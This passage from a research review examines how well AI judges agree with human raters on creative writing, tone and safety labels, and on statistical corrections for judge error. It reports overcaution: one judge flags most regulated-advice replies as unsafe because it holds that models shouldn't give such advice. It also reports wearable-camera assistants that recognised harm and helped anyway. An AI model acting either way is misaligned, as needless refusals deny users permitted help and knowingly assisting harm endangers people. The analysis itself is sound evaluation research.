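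In another study, *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a judge preferred the human writing. It scored plot synopses on their background, logic, development and originality, and human-written synopses averaged 2.69 out of 5 while machine-written ones averaged 2.02. These scores come from the best of many configurations, and a judge that rated the same item three times was consistent only 40% of the time. Still, prompting a judge to score separate parts of a plot seems able to change which kind of writing it favours, or at least to stop it from giving everything a 5.

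### Poems and short literary texts

The most favourable result is for poetry. Sawicki and colleagues reused 90 poems that Lamb and colleagues collected in 2015. Thirty came from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, and thirty from magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem. The other thirty came from a beginners' section of an online forum, where Lamb and colleagues chose poems that had received no positive comments. Each poem's reference label is based on where it appeared instead of the judgment of a panel of experts.

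Non-expert readers' ratings of quality had a rank correlation of −0.33 with venue, so they tended to prefer the beginners' poems. Their highest correlation was 0.38, for novelty. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o each ranked random sets of 15 poems, five from each source, and Sawicki and colleagues averaged the results over 100 sets. On quality, Claude's final ranking correlated with venue at 0.87 and GPT-4o's at 0.82. When the models classified poems one at a time, the correlations fell to 0.57 for Claude and 0.62 for GPT-4o.

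The score of 0.87 is easier to reach than it looks. A judge that identified every beginner's poem but couldn't tell poems in *Poetry* from those in the minor magazines would score 0.75 on average. In Claude's rankings, the gap between the minor magazines and the beginners was about twice the gap between *Poetry* and the minor magazines.

The prompts may also have helped the models. They asked for a list of the poems by author and title, so the models apparently saw the poets' names, which the Consensual Assessment Technique forbids. The published poems may also have been in the models' training data.

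Claude also didn't seem to distinguish between the criteria. The prompts defined "similarity" as the reverse of "innovativeness", yet Claude ranked the poems from *Poetry* highest on both. It was probably ranking by a general impression of quality regardless of the criterion.

Tourajmehr and colleagues report "strong agreement" between an AI judge and people on Persian literary texts that are usually about a sentence long. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o with the average rating of their two annotators, on 100 texts by ordinary people and 100 by GPT-3.5. The table shows the intraclass correlations for the human-written texts. The third column is a rough estimate of how well a third annotator would have matched that average, based on the formula for averages.

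| Quality | Two annotators with each other | A third annotator and the average (estimate) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the average | GPT-4o and the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Fluency | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.26 |
| Flexibility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Elaboration | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Claude was somewhat less useful than another annotator on all four qualities, and the gap was wider on the texts by GPT-3.5. Claude was still a better choice than GPT-4o, mainly because GPT-4o's fluency scores tended to go in the opposite direction from the annotators'.

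The same group got weaker results from the same collection a year later. In *CLIN* (2026), Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues had five people rate 200 texts on a three-point scale and compared their average ratings with those of seven AI judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For human-written texts, the average rank correlation was 0.40 for originality, 0.34 for overall creativity, 0.20 for emotion and 0.07 for attractiveness. Part of the drop comes from averaging strong and weak judges together. Worked examples, majority votes and debates between models did not consistently improve the results.

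Modarres and colleagues also replaced the AI judge with simple word statistics, such as how varied a text's vocabulary is. These statistics matched human ratings of originality, fluency and elaboration about as well as the best judge did. A judge's agreement with readers on elaboration may therefore reflect little more than how varied the text's vocabulary is.

### Why the results differ

The poems came from sources ranging from a leading magazine to a beginners' forum. The human-written stories that Tutone and colleagues used all came from one forum and were probably closer in quality, which lowers any correlation. Averaging also helped the poetry result, since each poem's score was the mean of about 17 rankings by the model. The poems' labels were based on editors' decisions, while each story's label came from about two readers.

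The choice of reference label matters even more. Claude agreed with the magazines' editors, while the non-expert readers tended to prefer poems that editors would have rejected. If the study had used the readers' ratings as the reference label, Claude's rankings would probably have correlated negatively with them, and the study would have reported that AI judges can't assess poetry.

AI judges agree with human raters most on qualities visible in the text, such as detail, and least on a story's effect on the reader, such as surprise or attraction. The lower agreement could come from a weakness in the judges or from differences among readers, since either could lower the correlation with the readers' average.

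### Training a judge on readers' votes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used far more readers by counting the upvotes that visitors to the WritingPrompts forum give to stories they like. In each of its 2,480 pairs of stories, the one with more upvotes counts as better.

Raw vote counts are a poor label because stories that were posted earlier or are longer tend to collect more votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later and so had less time to collect votes. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose counts differed by less than 25%. They also removed pairs until the longer story won half the time, down from 65%.

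Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best ready-made judge, choosing the winner 73% of the time. Smaller open models scored 56 to 60%, not far above chance. A reward model based on an eight-billion-parameter Llama and trained on 43,827 earlier pairs from the same forum reached 78%. Training on far more pairs without the rule about posting times reached only 65%, so the gain came from careful labels as well as from training.

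Asking for reasons didn't help here. A trained model that wrote out its reasoning before choosing scored 72%, lower than one that just chose. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, and that losers didn't typically have grammatical mistakes. Surprise is also the quality on which Llama 3.3 70B showed no agreement with readers.

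The results of Fein and colleagues and Tutone and colleagues look more alike when both are expressed as the percentage of pairs that the judge and readers put in the same order. Without ties, a Kendall's tau of 0.23 corresponds to about 62%. Llama 3.3 70B's agreement with readers on creativity was therefore close to that of smaller open models on LitBench and well below Claude's 73%. The comparison is rough because Llama gave many tied scores and LitBench leaves out the pairs with the closest votes.

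Nobody knows how close 78% is to the best possible score, because votes don't show how often one reader would agree with the rest. Some of the labels are probably noise, because many losing stories had only about 10 votes and a winner could have as few as 14. If two equally popular stories each attracted 12 votes on average, and the votes arrived independently, their totals would differ by four or more nearly half the time.

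A judge trained on one forum may also learn its users' preference for punchlines. Fein and colleagues checked their reward model by having GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts and asking 46 crowd workers to compare the stories that the reward model ranked best and worst. They report that the workers consistently agreed with the model. The best and worst of 64 stories are far apart in the model's ranking, so this check gives little evidence about close pairs. The LitBench benchmark remains in use. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains judges on critiques written by people, tests them on it in both answer orders.

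### Tone and manner

People also differ about how a chatbot should talk. Contreras collected 2,500 replies from 25 models to everyday requests. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the replies on five qualities, and none rated replies from its own company's models. Using the same rating statements, 151 crowd workers rated 300 of the replies.

| Quality | Reliability of the workers' average for one reply | Judges and workers, averaged by model | Estimate without noise in the workers' averages |
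|---|---|---|---|
| Deference (withholds its own judgment) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Guardedness (cautious, quick to refuse) | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The third column gives the correlation between the judges' average score for each model and the workers' average. The fourth gives that correlation divided by the square root of the reliability of the workers' averages, which estimates what the correlation would be with a very large number of workers. By that estimate, judges and workers rank models similarly on everything except deference, on which the judges also agreed least with one another.

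These estimates are imprecise. With 25 models, the 95% interval for guardedness runs from 0.18 to 0.84. Contreras also chose the 300 replies to cover the full range of the judges' scores, which tends to raise correlations.

Averages for whole models also hide a difference in how judges and workers rated verbosity. The judges' scores correlated at 0.87 with the number of words in a model's replies, but the workers' correlated at only 0.44. The judges seem to have rated verbosity mostly by length, while the workers apparently minded some long replies less than others.

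Contreras also asked the 25 models to describe their own behaviour. On responsiveness, these descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the workers'. A developer who checked a model's self-description only against AI judges could think it accurate when people would not. The statistical evidence for this is weak because it comes from one of five comparisons (p = 0.04).

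### Interpreting what someone meant

Researchers who conduct interviews face a related problem of working out what speakers meant beyond their literal words. Han and colleagues had five models write a one-sentence interpretation of each of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all the interpretations, and trained raters scored 60 of them for accuracy, nuance and coherence.

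The judge's ranking of the five models had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the raters' ranking, which could easily be chance with so few models. Han and colleagues recommend using judges to eliminate weak models, because the judge and the raters agreed on the bottom two. That agreement is weak evidence for a general rule, since two random rankings of five models would have the same bottom two a tenth of the time.

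Individual excerpts show more clearly where the judge and the raters disagreed. One interviewer said, "Right, right, oh my god, that's a lot", and a model interpreted this as astonishment. The raters gave the interpretation 4.89 out of 5. The judge gave it the equivalent of 2 for faithfulness, because the interpretation added information the speaker had not stated. In another case, a model turned "Mmm, for math teacher. Yeah, okay" into a description of the speaker's extensive experience as an educator. The judge gave that description 5, and the raters gave it 2.22.

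Some of this disagreement comes from the instructions. The judge used a ready-made definition of faithfulness, which rewards staying within the text provided, while the raters used a rubric that rewarded capturing implied meaning. A judge with the raters' rubric might have accepted the astonishment. The difference in instructions doesn't explain why the judge accepted the invented career, which fails both standards.

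### Whether taste has a right answer

All these agreement figures assume that people share preferences for a judge to match. Fein and colleagues argue that preferences for creative work do converge. They point out that creative-writing degrees at different institutions set very similar reading lists, and that expert writers agree closely when they rank poetry and prose. A sceptic can reply that teachers borrow each other's reading lists and experts learn their taste in the same places, so their agreement reflects a shared education, and readers without it might reasonably want something else.

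Tutone and colleagues describe creativity as intrinsically subjective because it depends on what the observer knows and likes, and they think this makes a standard measure very hard to establish. But their own finding that the AI judge is wrong about surprise relies on such a standard, since it assumes the judge should have matched the readers' average.

Sawicki and colleagues defend publication venue as a measure of poetic quality by comparing poetry to computer science, where people generally consider papers in prestigious journals better than papers without peer review. They acknowledge that poetry is subjective but consider venue a reasonable stand-in. The non-experts' ratings are the main difficulty for this view, because they ran consistently against venue on most criteria. Careless ratings would have had no relation to venue, so this pattern suggests that the readers shared a taste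 of their own.

The question "Is this a good poem?" has no single reference label, though narrower questions can have one, such as whether the editors of *Poetry* would accept a poem or whether visitors to a particular forum would vote for a story. A study can test a judge against either group as long as it names the group, but the result doesn't show that the judge recognises good writing in general.

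How much a single label leaves out depends on why individual raters differ from the average. When ten experts' ratings correlate at 0.29, their shared opinion accounts for only about 29% of the variation in any one expert's ratings. The rest could be steady personal taste, which is the human label variation that Plank wants researchers to keep, or it could be mood and haste. Having the same people rate the same works again a few weeks later would help separate the two, because a reader's taste should reappear and most of the effects of mood and haste should not. A larger panel would fix the problem if the rest were mostly mood and haste, but if it were mostly taste, a larger panel would only give a more precise average of people who want different things.

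## Harmful and borderline requests

When raters disagree about whether a chatbot should have answered a question, its developer still has to choose one behaviour, and an AI judge may then apply that choice to thousands of replies. How closely the judge agrees with human raters depends partly on what the judge and the raters were asked to decide.

### Three questions about one exchange

A parent whose toddler has opened a packet of a common painkiller might ask a chatbot how many tablets would be dangerous, and so might someone considering suicide. A rater may have to judge whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, or whether the chatbot was right to refuse, and the answers can differ. Reasonable people will disagree about whether the request is harmful. A reply that repeats the limit printed on the packet and gives the number of a poison helpline is harmless, even if the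 rater considers the request harmful. A flat refusal contains nothing harmful either, but it leaves the parent without help.

The chatbot can fail by refusing the parent or by giving a person at risk information that helps them hurt themselves. A judge can fail by approving either response. Raw agreement counts the two errors equally, although their consequences are very different.

Some labelling schemes mix the question of whether a reply is safe with the question of whether it refuses. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) used GPT-4o to label 60,000 replies in 12 South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Its definition of "safe" includes appropriate refusals, so a polite refusal fits two labels. In the paper's published examples, GPT-4o labelled a reply that condemned arson as "safe" and one that declined to teach shoplifting as a "refusal". A human rater and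 an AI judge could agree completely about a refusal and still choose different labels.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (May 2026) had six AI judges assess requests and replies separately. The judges first labelled each request as safe, unsafe or dual-use, meaning that it could serve good or bad ends. Among requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score or deciding on a visa extension, Google's Gemma 3 27B labelled 13% safe and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B labelled 81% safe. No judge labelled more than 8% of requests about violence, crime and similar subjects as safe.

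### Plainly harmful replies

Agreement is usually high when the harm is plain and raters only have to say whether a reply is harmful. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) checked two AI judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, against three people on 80 texts. The texts were chatbots' final answers and the reasoning the models wrote before answering. All five scored each text from 1 to 5 on 20 principles, such as physical harm, privacy and child safety, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as unsafe.

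On final answers, the average kappa for the unsafe label was 0.74 between a judge and a person and 0.68 between two people. On the reasoning, the averages were 0.71 and 0.62. These comparisons are fair because each is between two individual raters. But many of the 1,600 scores were easy. For example, a text about weapons will obviously score 1 for environmental damage. These easy scores probably raised all four averages.

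Agreement was lower when raters had to assess what a model understood than when they judged whether its reply was unsafe. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that see through a wearable camera. Three people checked GPT-4.1's verdicts on 225 replies and agreed with it 93.8% of the time on whether a reply was unsafe. The assistants were also asked what the user intended and who might get hurt, and GPT-4.1 compared their answers with reference answers. Agreement on the parts of that task was a little over 80%. The assistants often recognised a harm and helped anyway, so refusal rates alone would have been a misleading measure of what they understood.

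Replies written in character are harder to judge. In *When Personas Become Harmful* (2026), three annotators reviewed 60 replies that a language model had labelled harmful or safe.

| Replies | Number | Annotators' agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 | 93.3% |
| Safe, written without a persona | 15 | 95.6% |
| Safe, written in a persona | 15 | 75.6% |

The replies seem to be grouped by the judge's labels. If so, the bottom row means that people found harm in about a quarter of the in-character replies that the judge had passed. The row covers only 15 replies, and the three annotators' individual figures ranged from 67% to 87%, but the problem would not have been visible from the overall agreement of 89.4% alone.

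Some of the high agreement figures are for rating how severe a risk is. In *MME-Safety* (2026), which tests models on images as well as text, GPT-4o matched the human majority label for severity on 93.9% of the sampled test items, with a kappa of 0.90. Each of the 35 annotators labelled only 20 items, and a majority label is easier to match than a single person's.

Showing annotators AI verdicts before they finalize their labels can also bias a safety benchmark. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), one annotator sorted conversations with AI companions into nine categories, and six open models did the same. The kappa between the models' combined verdict and the annotator's labels was 0.59. The annotator then saw the models' verdicts and revised the labels, which became the benchmark's ground truth. This gives an unfair advantage to any judge scored against the revised labels, especially those six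 models.

### Advice in regulated fields

In the May 2026 study, GPT-4o mini wrote replies to 300 requests of the regulated kind and 56 about violence and similar subjects. The six judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each reply. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha among the judges on the English replies, with their average raw agreement in brackets.

| Question about the reply | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and similar |
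|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Is the reply safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Is it helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
| Does it explain the decision? | 0.54 (77.1%) | 0.52 (77.2%) |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 0.19 (85.4%) | 0.03 (53.8%) |

The judges agreed best on things they could point to in the text, such as a refusal of a violent request. They agreed worst on cultural sensitivity and on the safety of regulated advice, where alpha was slightly below zero in every language tested. (The French and Farsi figures for this category are identical in every column, probably because of a copying error.)

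Much of the disagreement about regulated advice came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the replies unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. One strict judge can lower agreement considerably. For example, if five judges passed every reply and a sixth flagged 79% of them, average agreement would be 74%, as it was here, and alpha would be −0.15. By contrast, GPT-4o mini, which had written the replies, gave every reply in this category the same safety label in all six languages, almost certainly "safe".

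The study has no human labels, so it can't show whether Haiku or the other judges were right. They may all have interpreted the replies correctly but applied different rules about financial advice. Stating in the prompt whether such advice is allowed might remove much of the disagreement.

The better figures for violence are also limited evidence, because GPT-4o mini mostly answered those requests with refusals or standard disclaimers. The judges therefore had little harmful text to find. The figures show that judges usually agree that a refusal is safe, which is a weaker finding than agreement about violent content.

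Judges also changed their verdicts when researchers translated a reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled an English reply "safe" but labeled the Hindi version "unsafe" for lacking warnings, although the English version lacked them too. In general, the model was better at noticing suitable content than at noticing what was missing. This matters for medical and financial replies, whose main fault may be a missing caution.

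### Near misses in IndicSafe

In IndicSafe, eighteen bilingual annotators checked a sample of 3,000 GPT-4o labels, balanced across languages, models and types of harm. The average kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was 0.64, compared with 0.67 between annotators on replies that more than one of them labelled. Given how often GPT-4o used each of the four labels, a kappa of 0.64 implies that it and the annotators agreed on roughly three-quarters of replies.

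Among request types, kappa was highest for harmful instructions (0.71) and health misinformation (0.70) and lowest for deliberately tricky or ambiguous prompts (0.56). Across languages, it ranged from 0.69 for Hindi to 0.57 for Nepali. Each language had about 250 replies, so differences of a few hundredths between languages mean little.

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also calculated a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, and this raised the average to 0.67. They ordered the labels as unsafe, ambiguous, refusal, safe, so confusing "ambiguous" with "unsafe" is penalised less than confusing "safe" with "unsafe". On misinformation, kappa rose from 0.59 to 0.71 with quadratic weights, which suggests that many disagreements there were between neighbouring labels. But it fell from 0.66 to 0.61 on hate speech and from 0.68 to 0.63 on harmless prompts. The order is debatable, as they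 acknowledge, because a refusal isn't a slightly less safe kind of reply. The figure for agreement between annotators is also 0.67, but it appears to be unweighted, so the match doesn't show that GPT-4o is as good as a person.

Some disagreement comes from differences in the instructions. The annotators' guidelines told them to choose "unsafe" when a reply felt 60/40 unsafe, and GPT-4o's prompt had no such rule. That may help explain why GPT-4o passed unsafe replies more often than it flagged harmless ones. In a separate review of 400 replies, it had passed 33 that were unsafe and flagged 15 that were harmless. If it called about 19% of those 400 replies unsafe, as it did over the whole benchmark, it missed about a third of the unsafe ones.

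The benchmark's main finding is that a model's replies to the same prompt received the same label in all 12 languages only 12.8% of the time. The models do behave differently across languages, but errors by the judge, GPT-4o, add to the differences. If every reply deserved the same label and GPT-4o mislabelled a random 5% of them, all 12 labels would match only 54% of the time.

### High agreement and low kappa in MHSafeEval

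*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp et al., 2026) reports a judge that agreed with experts on 78 to 87% of dialogues but had a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.39. The judge, GPT-4o mini, rated conversations between simulated clients and chatbot counsellors from 1 to 5 for clinical harm, and a score of 2 or more counted as harmful. Two experts, who did not see the judge's scores, gave a yes-or-no verdict on 100 of these dialogues. The published percentages correspond to the following counts, which leave out dialogues on which an expert was neutral.

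| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogues the expert called harmful | 82 | 67 |
| Of these, the judge also called harmful | 75 | 63 |
| Dialogues the expert called harmless | 9 | 23 |
| Of these, the judge also called harmless | 4 | 9 |
| Raw agreement | 86.8% | 80.0% |
| Raw agreement if the judge always said "harmful" | 90.1% | 74.4% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Expert A rated nearly all the dialogues harmful, so a judge that called everything harmful would have agreed with Expert A more often than GPT-4o mini did. Kappa is low because harmless dialogues are rare, just as it is low when violations are rare. The useful evidence is how the judge rates the harmless dialogues, and there are only 9 and 23 of them.

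Lee and colleagues conclude that the judge aligns strongly with the experts, noting that it flagged 91 to 95% of the dialogues they considered harmful (its recall). But it also flagged 5 of the 9 dialogues that Expert A considered harmless and 14 of the 23 that Expert B considered harmless. One reason may be the cut-off, since the scale describes a score of 2 as "Minimal Concern".

False alarms matter because whenever the judge finds no harm in a conversation, the system revises the simulated client's approach and tries again, up to five times. The judge eventually found harm in 91 to 99.7% of cases. If it wrongly flagged 40% of harmless conversations, five independent harmless conversations would produce at least one false alarm 92% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because repeated attempts on one chatbot aren't independent and the harmless dialogues in the sample may have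 been unusually borderline. Even so, the validation doesn't rule out that false alarms produced a good part of those rates.

The two experts had different thresholds. On the 86 dialogues that both rated, the counts imply that they agreed between 72% and 81% of the time, so the judge's raw agreement with each is about as good as could be expected. A second AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, agreed with GPT-4o mini on only 41 to 62% of the counsellors' turns, depending on which chatbot wrote them, so whether a turn counted as harmful depended heavily on the choice of judge.

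### Style and safety verdicts

A judge may agree with people for the wrong reason. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse, so apologetic wording is common in safe replies. Suppose a validation set has equal numbers of safe and unsafe replies, and that 80% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones contain an apology. A judge that only looked for apologies would be right 85% of the time.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges for this kind of error. Their 2,303 pairs of replies covered misinformation, child sexual abuse material, self-harm, toxicity and sexually explicit content. Three trained annotators compared each pair. In one test, a judge compared a reply with a copy of itself that differed only in a surface feature, so the right verdict was a tie. The score was the share of comparisons the altered copy won minus the share it lost.

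For apologetic wording, GPT-4 Turbo scored 97 and GPT-4o 83, so they nearly always chose the apologetic copy as safer. Command R scored −49, and the larger Command R Plus scored −2, close to ideal. Both are made by Cohere, where Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant work. Most judges slightly penalised extra length, unlike the judges that favoured padded answers in general chat. Many also marked down copies that cited an invented source.

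Apologetic wording and reply order had smaller effects when the two replies came from different models. Apologetic wording changed a model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and reply order changed it by up to 29. Shifts this large can reverse a comparison between two chatbots, so one that apologises more may rank as safer even when its replies are just as harmful.

The judges matched the annotators' majority on 62 to 71% of pairs, and agreement varied widely by type of harm. Larger models agreed more than smaller ones but weren't consistently less sensitive to style, so a developer who picked the judge with the highest agreement could end up with one that is easily swayed by apologies. Some of the disagreement may also come from the annotators having training and a detailed rubric that the judges did not.

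A panel of three judges, chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions, did better than the individual judges but still favoured apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether a reply contains misinformation. This would also separate harm from refusal, which judges can confuse when a reply contains an apology. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to current judges, but anyone can repeat this kind of copy test without human labels.

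### The same conversations, rated by 112 people

Most of these studies relied on two or three raters per item, too few to show how opinion divides. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes the Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety collection, which was built to show these divisions. Many people rated each conversation, and the data include every vote along with the rater's gender, age group, and race or ethnicity. The raters assessed five categories, which *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) lists as harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of safety policy.

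The number of raters matters most for borderline conversations. If 45% of the population considers a conversation unsafe, the majority of a three-person panel will call it unsafe 43% of the time. With a panel of 112, this will happen about 12% of the time, and the split in the votes will also show that opinion is nearly even.

Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024), in *Annotation alignment*, compared GPT-4 with 112 DICES raters from ten groups defined by race and gender, all of whom had rated the same 350 conversations. GPT-4's ratings correlated more strongly with the raters' average (0.59) than the median rater's did (0.51).

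That is a low bar, because individual ratings vary so much. A correlation of 0.51 with the average implies that two individual raters correlate at about 0.26. The average of 112 people is very stable, though, so a judge that fully captured what the raters had in common would correlate with it at close to 1. GPT-4's correlation of 0.59 accounts for about 35% of the variation in the average, and disagreement among raters can't explain the rest.

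The evidence is less clear on whether GPT-4 agrees with some groups of raters more than others, and Movva and colleagues found that settling this would take a larger dataset. With 350 conversations, a correlation of 0.59 has a margin of error of about ±0.07, so modest differences between groups are hard to establish. Movva and colleagues did find that GPT-4 could not predict when one group would consider a conversation more unsafe than another group.

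### A written policy or the public's view

A developer can check a safety judge against a written policy or against what the public considers harmful. Disagreement between two raters applying a policy needs fixing, because one of them has misread the rule or the rule is unclear. If the raters represent the public, a 60 to 40 split is a result to report, and a judge that outputs only "unsafe" omits that division of opinion.

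*All that Agrees Is Not Gold* compares crowd raters with trust and safety experts, who specialise in applying content rules. More than 100 crowd raters labelled 350 conversations between people and chatbots that already had labels based on the experts' judgment. The disagreements between the two groups followed patterns in the conversations' structure and content and in the reasons raters gave, so carelessness can't explain all of them. An AI judge that contradicts an expert's label on a conversation where the groups disagree may be agreeing with most of the public.

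A developer can put a policy's text in the judge's prompt, which would have given the six judges in the May 2026 study the same answer on financial advice. But borderline requests are often ones that the policy's writers didn't foresee. The painkiller question might fall under both a rule on medical information and a rule on self-harm, which could require different replies.

The public can notice harms that a policy overlooks, but lay raters may not recognise a dangerous dose or know what the law forbids. The result also depends on how the developer combines the votes. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, study the effects of combining safety ratings and argue that there is no clear ground truth for what a model should do. Suppose three raters each have an independent 20% chance of flagging a reply. The reply counts as unsafe 49% of the time if one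 flag is enough, 10% of the time if a majority must flag it, and under 1% of the time if all three must. Adding raters doesn't settle how large a minority should be enough to block a reply.

A policy is the better standard for enforcement because the developer has to apply one rule to everyone. Public ratings are more useful for testing the policy. If 40% of raters call a reply harmful when the policy label is "safe", the judge that followed the policy made no error, but the developer has a reason to reconsider the rule, particularly if most of those raters belong to one group. The developer has to ask people to find that out, since GPT-4 could not predict such differences between groups.

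## Deciding what a judge can be used for and correcting its errors

A judge that enforces a content policy has to be right about each reply, so what matters is how well it agrees with people on single items. Training labels also need agreement on single items, although random errors harm training less than a consistent preference for one style does. A leaderboard can be accurate despite many wrong verdicts if the errors average out, as they did when an automatic grader ranked models on olympiad proofs.

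If a judge's scores are used to claim that one system is better by a certain amount, the judge must agree with human raters on the size of the difference, not only on which system is better. Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, studied programs that a tool had converted from machine code back into source code. This code is hard to read because the original names are gone. Claude Sonnet 5 rewrote it with descriptive names and comments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated both versions for usefulness from 1 to 5. A human rater who didn't know the study's hypotheses scored 20 of the pairs.

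| | Raw code | Rewritten code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 |
| AI judge | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.77, and both the rater and the judge nearly always preferred the rewritten code to the raw code. But the gap between the two versions' scores was 2.8 times as large for the judge, mainly because it scored the raw code much lower than the rater did. The exaggeration varied with the quality being scored, and for the usefulness of comments the gaps were almost the same (3.85 for the judge and 3.45 for the rater).

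One volunteer and 20 pairs can't establish the true ratio. The rater had no experience of this kind of code, and an expert might find the raw version as useless as the judge did. On the few pairs that the rater scored twice, the scores matched exactly only a quarter of the time. Still, a correlation of 0.77 can't support a claim that rewriting adds 3.45 points. To support it, the paper would need to have people rate both versions of a larger sample and report the gap they found between the versions beside the judge's.

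### How many human labels

An agreement rate measured on *n* items has a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n), where *a* is the rate. Halving the margin takes four times as many labeled items, so at 85% agreement it falls from about 7 points either way with 100 items to 3.5 with 400.

A particular claim often rests on far fewer items than the total. If 10 of 100 replies are harmful and the judge catches 9 of them, its recall is 90%, with an interval from about 60% to 98%. The interval is wide because recall is calculated from only the 10 harmful replies.

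Hard items have the same problem. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 90% of 320 ordinary items and 65% of 80 hard ones. Overall agreement is 85%, with a margin of error of 3.5 points, but the margin on the hard items is more than 10 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 350 hard items. Researchers can label extra hard items, as long as they weight hard items by their real share when calculating overall agreement.

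Each domain needs its own sample because a judge's errors can change direction between domains, as Claude Opus 4.6's did between two kinds of medical case. In a sample that pooled the two, the errors would have partly cancelled out.

### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose a judge flags 20% of a chatbot's replies. It catches 90% of harmful replies (its sensitivity, another name for recall) and passes 90% of harmless ones (its specificity). Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula in 1978, for medical screening tests, that recovers the true rate:

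true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate is 0.10 / 0.80, or 12.5%. Of 1,000 replies, 125 would be harmful. The judge would flag about 112 of those and about 88 of the 875 harmless ones, 200 in total. The raw rate of 20% is therefore 60% higher than the corrected rate.

The two 90% figures are also estimates, so the interval around the result must account for their uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to calculate one that does. If the judge labelled 1,000 replies and the researchers measured its error rates on 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones, the interval runs from about 4% to 19%. Treating the error rates as exact would narrow it to 9% to 16%.

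Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty about specificity. If specificity were 86%, the same 20% of flags would imply a true rate of only 8%. When harm is rare, labels on harmless replies are therefore more useful than labels on harmful ones. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about 10 items of each type first, then using the results to decide how to split the rest. In this example, their rule would give about four harmless replies for each harmful one.

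*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses resampling to account for uncertainty in its corrected estimates. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of items from different reviewers as similar or not. On a calibration set of 164 pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers redrew the papers and both error rates 10,000 times, applying the correction formula each time. They acknowledge that this assumes the same error rates across all pairs.

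The formula can also give a negative rate, as it would if the judge in the example flagged only 8% of replies, fewer than its false alarms alone should produce. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines judges of transaction agents, discusses a batch in which the judge flagged nothing and concludes that nobody can put a limit on the true rate without independent human labels. That is slightly too strong if the judge's recall is known. With a recall of 20%, no flags in 100 conversations would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%. But recall measured on other material may not apply to that batch.

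### Combining human and judge labels

If people are already labelling replies, they could estimate the harm rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting the judge is more precise than this. Even in the most favourable case, where half the items are positive, a judge that is equally accurate on both classes has to be right more than about 85% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes met the condition, though one smaller model did on an easier benchmark.

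Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses human labels to measure a judge's error and correct for it. The judge labels everything, and people label a random sample. Suppose the judge flags 20% of all replies. In a sample of 200, it flags 44 (22%) and people flag 27 (13.5%). The judge's rate is 8.5 points higher than people's in the sample, so the estimated share of all replies that people would flag is 20 − 8.5, or 11.5%.

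A tuned version starts from the human raters' 13.5% and adjusts it by part of the difference between the judge's overall rate and its rate in the sample. With a weight of 0.55, the estimate is 13.5 + 0.55 × (20 − 22), or 12.4%. The weight depends on how well the judge's labels predict the human ones. If they don't predict them at all, the weight is near zero and the estimate stays close to 13.5%.

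The formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* allow a comparison for the example above, with a true rate of 12.5%, a random sample of 200 human labels and a very large number of judge labels.

| Method | Margin of error |
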